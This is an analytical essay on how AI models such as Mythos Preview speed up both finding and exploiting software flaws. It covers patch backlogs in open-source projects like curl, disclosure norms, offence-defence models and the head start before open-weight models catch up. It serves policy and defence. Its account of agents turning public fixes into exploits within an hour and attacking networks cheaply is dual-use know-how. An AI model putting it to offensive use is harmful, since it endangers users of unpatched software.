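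Firefox users could not have fully protected themselves by updating faster, because Mozilla publishes its source code and anyone can see a fix before the release that contains it. For the 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues tested, the median time between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days, while Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in under an hour. An attacker who could also escape the browser's sandbox would have had more than two weeks to use that exploit before users could install the fix. Smaller projects have the same problem. The OCaml maintainer saw probes about ten minutes after a fix was proposed.

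### Flaws waiting for a fix

A software maker must first fix a flaw, and then users must install the fix. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, expects the second step to take even longer than the first. He also thinks the delay helps attackers, who can use the same tools to find the same flaws before projects have the time and people to fix them.

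AI has given software makers a much longer backlog of vulnerabilities to fix. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. When Glasswing launched, makers had fixed under 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found.

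Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part. The table compares them with the May figures, which come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |
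| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and patched about three. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. The backlog of security work is probably smaller, because some reports are duplicates or describe harmless bugs, and many had only just arrived.

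The low share of all findings that have been fixed mostly reflects a delay before maintainers receive the reports. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings by November, and Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

Critics read the figures more harshly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic would not release details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while total findings had grown by almost 12,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without the ledger entry changing status, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability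 data. The higher figure is the better estimate of finished fixes, but VulnCheck is right that discovery is far ahead of repair.

VulnCheck also found that the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. It had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. If that explains most of the duplicates, many of the flaws are already fixed and the backlog is smaller than it looks, but attackers could also have found those flaws during the wait.

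### Why companies fix flaws faster than volunteers

Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for checking their own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. That is roughly 30 times the patch rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordination with whoever reported the flaw. Access to Mythos Preview cannot explain the difference, because the companies used a public model, Opus 4.7.

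When vendors work through their backlog of fixes, their customers have more patches to install. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects the number in its releases to keep growing. Customers who were already taking 43 days to patch will have more changes to test, though a single update can deliver many fixes.

The same flood of reports has strained curl, a small project. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. The pause gave the maintainers a rest, but anyone who found a serious flaw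 on 1 July had to wait a month to report it through the usual channels.

The reports kept coming. In October they reached about ten a day for a stretch, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

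Only 11% of the 45 curl reports were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, while Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms are valid. The figures differ partly because Anthropic's counts real bugs even when the maintainer does not plan to fix them, and 41 of the curl reports, or 91%, described real problems. The model was good at finding mistakes in curl but bad at judging whether they mattered. Curl had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, and it has been searched for bugs too heavily to be typical.

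The few people who can review vulnerability reports are also the ones who write the fixes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that OSS Scanner sends its findings, without human review, to projects that ask for them. This avoids the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic by leaving the review to maintainers. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

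### Faster releases and tighter deadlines

Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are ready at random times and go out with the next update, the average wait falls from about 15 days to three or four. That would remove most of the 19-day gap but still leave days for an agent that needs an hour. To close the gap completely, Mozilla would have to release each fix and its source code at the same time.

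Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. The project had published only two others of that severity since 2021. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 9 October 2026, the release was by then also due to fix 23 less serious vulnerabilities. The earlier date meant users would get these fixes sooner, but the maintainers had less time to prepare and test them.

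Governments are also asking for more speed. Britain's NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours. In the European Union, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, according to TNW (2026). Neither change adds staff to do the work, so an organisation that takes 43 days to patch can meet a deadline of hours for a few exposed systems only by patching others later, which may still be the right choice.

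### Why some projects have given up secrecy

By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 45 days are meant to give users time to update. But the agents in the Firefox test needed little more than the code change to build exploits, so withholding the details after a patch is public now protects users much less.

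Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched still helps if nobody else finds it. In the Harvard data, which predates AI agents, 9.5% of Chrome flaws were reported a second time within three months. A 90-day embargo therefore already carried about a one-in-ten risk that someone else would find the flaw. The duplicate reports that Linux maintainers now receive suggest that this risk has grown for software that many people search for flaws.

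On 26 October, curl followed Linux into public reporting by requiring everyone to report flaws of low or medium severity in the open (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so the rule covers most reports. Stenberg hopes that more people will help to assess reports and check fixes. People with AI tools were already searching each new set of fixes for mistakes and similar flaws, and the project would rather have that scrutiny before a release.

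Stenberg accepts that attackers will have a slightly longer window. This may do more harm than the severity ratings suggest, because those ratings apply to single flaws, and a minor flaw can become useful as one step in a chain. But public reports also hurt anyone who secretly holds a chain, because they shorten the time that the flaws they describe stay usable.

### Letting AI write the fixes

Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that OSS Scanner's reports come with proposed fixes. Some of the patches proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. One suggestion had the problem backwards and would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the reported bugs were still open.

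A tool that writes patches but doesn't check them can shorten only part of the wait. If understanding a flaw and reviewing the fix take three hours and writing the patch takes one, automating the writing lets a maintainer handle a third more flaws. Anthropic's incoming reports would have had to fall to about a seventh of their number for patching to keep up. Maintainers also have to keep checking carefully, because a bad patch in a library such as curl reaches everyone who uses it.

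In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to TNW. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and finding designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Anthropic announced a scanning programme at the same time, and a person must approve every patch it produces. Credits pay for computing, but the curl and Glasswing accounts both describe a shortage of people who know the code.

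### When a hurried update costs more than it saves

Organisations often test updates on a few machines first because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. A failure like that shows up almost immediately after installation, so even a few hours' trial on a small group of machines would catch it. Subtler faults, such as a payroll program that fails at the end of the month, take longer to appear.

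Suppose a company tests each update for six days before installing it, and the tests catch a fault in one update out of 200. If each such fault would have cost $200,000, skipping the tests costs an average of $1,000 per update. If a break-in would cost $5 million, skipping the tests saves money only when installing the update six days sooner lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 5,000.

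For a single ordinary flaw, it probably would not. Attackers have used about 1 in 435 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If 1% of the organisations with such a flaw were attacked through it in those six days, the risk to this company would be about 1 in 43,500. But a monthly update that fixes 100 such flaws would carry 100 times that risk, well above the threshold. A single flaw in an internet-facing server that criminals were already attacking would also exceed it. The company should install those fixes quickly, but it has time to test a minor fix to an internal program.

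Patching quickly is harder and riskier for equipment that has to keep running. Xiao and colleagues list industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances among the systems most at risk from cheap N-day exploits. Their owners may be able to update them only during fixed maintenance periods, or may depend on the manufacturer for any change. A faulty update could stop a production line or take a hospital device out of use.

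Industrial control systems receive minor updates every 178 days on average, according to the Marine Corps study. A fix that is ready at a random time and ships with the next update waits about 89 days. If a plant installs updates only during a yearly shutdown, the average wait grows by another six months. No plausible improvement in patching would shorten the total wait to hours.

Such systems need protection that works while the flaw is unpatched. The owner can disconnect them from the internet or separate them from the rest of the network. Anthropic's general advice for networks includes stricter default settings, a second login check and detailed activity logs, none of which depends on a patch. Manufacturers can also write new versions in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, as Xiao and colleagues recommend. That would reduce the number of flaws needing a patch, but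 a hospital or factory would benefit only after replacing its old equipment.

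## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In the long run, cheaper discovery of flaws probably favours software makers that fix them quickly, because they can search their own code with the same AI agents that attackers use. The benefit is probably greatest for phones and browsers, where an attacker must combine several flaws. Organisations that patch slowly are already worse off and may stay that way. How long attackers keep an early advantage depends on how many flaws are left to find, and on whether defenders can fix them before models without safeguards catch up.

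Researchers call the relative advantage between attackers and defenders the *offence-defence balance*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tools that find software flaws help both sides and can shift the balance unpredictably. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side is ahead is less useful than pushing the balance towards defence. That is a sensible aim for policy, but a company deciding how much to spend on finding flaws still needs to know whether finding them makes its software safer.

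### Whether software can run out of flaws

Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, argued that the value of fixing flaws depends on whether they are sparse or plentiful. Fixing 100 flaws removes half of them from a program that has 200, but only 0.1% from one that has 100,000. If flaws are plentiful, attackers and defenders will mostly find different ones, so a defender's fixes do little to stop an attacker. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Different people tend to find the same easy ones, so he still wanted the US government to fix almost every flaw it found.

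In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a speech at the Black Hat security conference, another security expert, Dan Geer (2014), called on the US government to buy up the world's vulnerabilities. It would pay ten times any competing bid and make them all public, according to Threatpost's *Dan Geer Security at the Forefront of Policy Decisions*. The plan would work only if flaws were sparse, and Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* objected that they might not be as rare as Geer thought. AI agents strengthen that objection, because sellers could use them to keep finding flaws for as long as a search cost less than the guaranteed tenfold price.

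Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), tested whether the supply of flaws shrinks, in which case people should find fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. Rescorla saw no clear decline in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. On the most favourable reading, data on 1,391 flaws in many programs implied that people would take about 2.5 years to find half of them, but the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

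If the supply barely shrinks, publishing a flaw may do more harm than good, because the fix tells every attacker about it. In Rescorla's model, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, C_private is the damage from attacks while it is secret, and C_public is the damage after it becomes public. If p were 12.7%, the rediscovery rate in the Harvard data, secret attacks would have to do almost seven times as much damage as public ones to justify disclosure. If p were 50%, they would have to do only as much.

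AI agents probably make it more likely that attackers will independently find a flaw that defenders have found, which strengthens the case for disclosing it. But agents also turn patches into exploits, which increases the harm from attacks after disclosure and weakens that case. Faster patching reduces that harm, so the benefit of finding flaws depends more than before on how quickly users install the fixes.

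In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment replied that Rescorla's database left out many flaws and often gave the wrong age for those it included. Ozment also found that rediscovery was too common in Microsoft's products to ignore. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter collected better data by tracing 140 flaws through the full change history of OpenBSD. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year period to 28 in the second. According to the best-fitting statistical model, people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which implies that about 42 remained.

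The supply of old flaws was therefore shrinking, but slowly, since the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so part of the fall may reflect less searching. They chose OpenBSD because its developers put security first, so other software may improve more slowly. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, although their developers were not necessarily writing safer code than before.

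An estimate of how many flaws remain in a program covers only those that the search methods behind it can find. A better model can find new flaws in code that seemed nearly free of them. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that decades of searching had missed. But defenders don't have to remove every flaw, only those that attackers can find. If both sides use similar models, a software maker that fixes what those models find could be fairly safe, even if its program still contains thousands of other flaws.

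In a 14 September post in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, Schneier (2026) predicted that the number of vulnerabilities found would keep rising as models improve, then fall as they run out of flaws to find. Microsoft had fixed about 570 vulnerabilities in its July update, 620 in August and 972 in September, each a record. Schneier saw this as AI helping defenders more than attackers, but did not know how high the number of discoveries would go or how soon it would fall.

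So far there is evidence only for the predicted rise. A fall in Microsoft's monthly count would not alone confirm the rest of the forecast, because the company might have searched less or fallen behind on fixes. It would be better evidence if a new, stronger model searched the same code and found few flaws. Firefox had not reached that point in the spring, when Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in it as the model's predecessor had.

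Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) suggests why the forecast could be right only for some software. In heavily studied programs such as Chrome, flaws are sparse enough that each fix helps. But programmers keep adding flaws to the enormous amount of other code. Discoveries could therefore fall in Chrome while continuing to rise elsewhere.

### When both sides search harder

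Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. They found that attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker gets a zero-day only from a flaw that the defender has missed:

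expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws. The last column gives the number of flaws an attacker has to find, on average, to get one that the defender has missed.

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's expected zero-days | Finds needed for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 75 | 19 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

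When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so almost everything the attacker finds is a zero-day. As both improve, the attacker's number of zero-days grows until each side finds half the flaws. After that it falls, because the defender has also found most of the flaws the attacker finds, which makes them worthless to the attacker. The defender's last few discoveries raise the attacker's costs the most. If the defender goes from finding 90 flaws out of 100 to finding 99, a zero-day becomes ten times as expensive for the attacker, while going from 10 to 50 less than doubles the cost.

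Defenders eventually win only because they can cover every way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with missile defence, where some interceptors always miss and a ship probably can't launch enough of them to stop every missile. If so, more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker.

The model assumes, among other things, that each side's discoveries are independent, but people who use the same AI models often find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours the defender, because more of what the attacker finds is already known. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automated searching unclear, because greater search power helps attackers while greater overlap helps defenders. The duplicate reports to Linux suggest that the overlap is now large, at least in popular software.

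The model also excludes new flaws introduced during the contest. If the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws and a new release adds 20, the attacker needs to find an average of four flaws to get a zero-day, instead of ten. Defenders gain an advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that tools good enough to do this would decisively favour defence.

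The model's third assumption, which matters most in 2026, is that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. If a maker finds 90 of 100 flaws but has fixed only 20, an attacker can still use 80. Maintainers of the open-source projects in Anthropic's search had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, so the number of fixes is a better measure of these projects' defence than the number of discoveries. Even if AI found nearly every flaw in such a project, the project could remain in the early part of the table, where better searching on both sides helps the attacker.

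### Whether attackers learn faster

An AI agent improves its work by trying something, checking the result and trying again. Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig argues that this favours attackers, according to *The Collapse* on Zero Day Clock, a website that campaigns about the speed of AI attacks. An agent can check at once whether an exploit works. A defender has to decide whether an alert is real or whether a whole system is secure, and may wait months for an answer that is still uncertain. If AI improves fastest at tasks with easy, clear checks, it should improve faster at attack than at defence.

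The argument is convincing for detecting intruders but weaker for finding flaws. A software maker that runs an agent on its own code can check for a crash as easily as an attacker can. Carlini and colleagues looked for memory errors partly because a standard testing tool reliably separates real ones from a model's mistakes. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

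Fixes are harder to check than exploits. A test can confirm that a patch stops one attack, but not that it stops every variation or leaves everything else in the program working. The patches that Anthropic's scanner proposed for curl still needed careful human review. Attackers therefore probably have an advantage between a flaw's discovery and its repair.

Attackers get clear feedback when they test an exploit on their own copy of a program, but they lose it on a real network. There, an exploit may fail because of a defence the attacker can't see. The failure may also alert the defenders, so an agent that can try a thousand times on its own copy may get only one try against the real target.

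Defenders also have advantages that do not depend on faster learning. A software maker has its own source code, which attackers often lack for commercial products, and can search a new version for flaws before releasing it. A flaw found before release needs no public fix and exposes no users. Carlini and colleagues expect searching before release to become one of the main ways AI helps defenders.

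Software makers can also remove whole classes of flaws at once. Schneier pointed out in 2014 that tools and coding practices that do this improve security a great deal, even if flaws are plentiful. Languages that prevent memory errors are the main example, but their protection is incomplete. Mythos Preview found a memory error in software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer. The software was written in such a language, but the error was in one of the places where the programmer had to bypass the language's protections to work with the hardware. The model did not manage to build a working exploit.

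### Why chains favour defenders

An exploit chain needs a working exploit at every barrier, so a defender can stop it by fixing any one of the flaws it uses. At any single barrier, the defender still has to guard every way through, since the attacker needs only one.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how many spare flaws the attacker knows. Suppose defenders fix some share of all flaws, chosen independently of the ones the attacker knows. The attacker gets through a layer if at least one flaw they know in it remains unfixed. The table shows the chance of getting through all the layers.

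| Share of flaws fixed | One layer, one flaw | One layer, three flaws | Four layers, one flaw each | Four layers, three flaws each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 6% | 59% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Spare flaws help an attacker a lot when defenders fix half the flaws. An attacker with three flaws for each of four layers still has a better than even chance of a working chain. If defenders fix 90%, spare flaws hardly help against four layers, though an attacker with three flaws still gets through a single layer about a quarter of the time.

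Cheap AI searches give attackers more spare flaws to exploit, but they also help defenders fix more. If both happen, well-maintained phones and browsers, which have several layers of defense, should become harder to attack in the long run, while a print server or firewall with one main barrier benefits much less. This assumes the layers are separate. The extra layers add less protection than the table indicates if one flaw can defeat two of them, or if an attacker can steal a password and avoid the software altogether.

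### Which victims become worth attacking

Even if most software becomes safer, AI can make more people worth attacking. In 2010 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why so many people with poor security escape harm. Herley distinguished mass attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and has to earn much more from each one. The effort makes sense only for the few victims who are visibly worth more than average, so most people never face a targeted attack.

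AI agents weaken this distinction because they can do the separate work for each victim at little cost. The smallest gain that makes an attack worthwhile is:

break-even gain = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that pay

If each attempt takes $2,000 of a person's time and one in ten succeeds, each successful attack has to bring in $20,000 to break even. If an agent makes the same attempt for $170, that figure falls to $1,700. A small firm that could never have paid $20,000 may then be worth attacking. The PaperCut campaign fits this pattern, because agents worked separately inside the networks of hundreds of organisations.

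An attacker still has to collect the money, often by negotiating with the victim, and risks arrest. If these other costs come to $1,000 per attempt, the break-even gain falls only from $30,000 to $11,700, a much smaller drop than if AI charges were the only cost.

Herley's distinction applies to people and organisations, but a similar question is why attackers ignore most flaws. They used only 0.23% of those disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. If developing exploits took too much skilled work, reducing that work should lead attackers to use many more flaws. If a few good exploits already gave them access to all the victims they could handle, reducing it would change little until agents also made each victim less work to deal with. Both explanations are probably partly true. The PaperCut case suggests that agents can remove both limits, at least for easy targets.

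The organisations most at risk are those that do little to defend themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that lag behind in security, points out that defenders benefit from Garfinkel and Dafoe's result only if they invest. In the formula, if a defender finds and fixes no flaws, the attacker keeps every flaw they discover, however good the defender's available tools are.

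Most organisations rely on the makers of their software to find its flaws. A hospital benefits from Microsoft's 972 fixes only once it has installed them, and until then each fix may help someone attack it. AI can therefore help the company that makes a product while leaving some of its customers worse off, a difference that an average across all defenders would not show.

### How long a head start lasts

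Developers can restrict access to their strongest models to give defenders time to prepare, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The restriction stops working once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in the summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

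The four-month gap comes from short tasks that each test a particular skill. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

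Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one Opus run. The DeepSeek model did not get as far through the network, so the extra attempts would help only with steps it could sometimes complete.

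AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's large jump in ability. Later evidence is mixed. Kimi K3 failed the tests on Chrome's V8 engine in July, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. Open-weight models may therefore catch up sooner at moving through networks than at building the hardest exploits.

A four-month head start is slightly too short for a typical fix. If defenders find a flaw on the first day, the vendor takes the customary 90 days to fix it, and an organisation takes the median 43 days to install the patch, the process takes 133 days. That is 11 days longer than four months, but well under seven months. An industrial plant that updates once a year would take six months on average just to install the patch.

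A lag of four to seven months for Mythos Preview would have ended between early August and early November. By then, maintainers had patched only a small share of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The head start let companies such as Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws, but it was far too short for many volunteer projects.

Each new restricted model gives defenders another head start. If they always have a model four to seven months ahead of what attackers can use, they can find most flaws first. They stay ahead only if they can fix each new batch of flaws before attackers get a comparable model, and every better model gives them more to fix. The head start also doesn't protect against an attacker who gains access to a restricted model, or a government with an equally good model of its own.

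Restricting access also keeps the best tools from most defenders. A small software maker without access has to wait for a weaker public model or for someone else to search its code for vulnerabilities. AI developers can reduce this disadvantage by searching other people's software on their behalf, as Anthropic does, but that sends still more reports to the maintainers who have to write the fixes.

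### Anthropic's forecast and its critics

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers once the industry has adjusted. They compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. When fuzzers came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers find flaws. They did, but they also became a standard part of defence, and large projects now use them to test important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues think that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous regardless".

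The precedent of fuzzers supports Anthropic's forecast for finding flaws, but AI agents can do more than fuzzers. A fuzzer produces crashes, and someone with rare skills still has to turn one into an exploit. Mythos Preview can both find flaws and write exploits for them, so it removes a shortage of experts that used to limit attackers. Agents can also write patches, which fuzzers cannot, but people still have to review those patches. Anthropic has an interest in its forecast because it develops these models and sells access to them.

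Zero Day Clock takes the opposite view, that the gap between attackers and defenders will keep widening unless the economics of software change. Software makers often do not pay for the damage caused by flaws in their products, so they have little reason to spend more on security. Patches also reveal flaws to attackers long before many users install them. These are good reasons to doubt that better tools alone will close the gap.

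The site overstates how long organisations are exposed when it puts the figure at 99.9% of a vulnerability's lifecycle. The figure comes from comparing an exploit made within an hour with a patch installed after about 20 days, but attackers never use the great majority of flaws. The site also predicts that the time to exploit will keep collapsing, but attackers gain little from more speed once exploits arrive within hours.

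The two forecasts differ mainly on whether makers and users will fix flaws much faster. Carlini and colleagues expect that defenders will eventually catch flaws before new code ships, which would make the speed of patching less important. That could happen within a few years for a browser whose maker tests every change with AI, but it would take far longer for equipment already in factories and hospitals. That equipment will keep running today's code until someone updates or replaces it.
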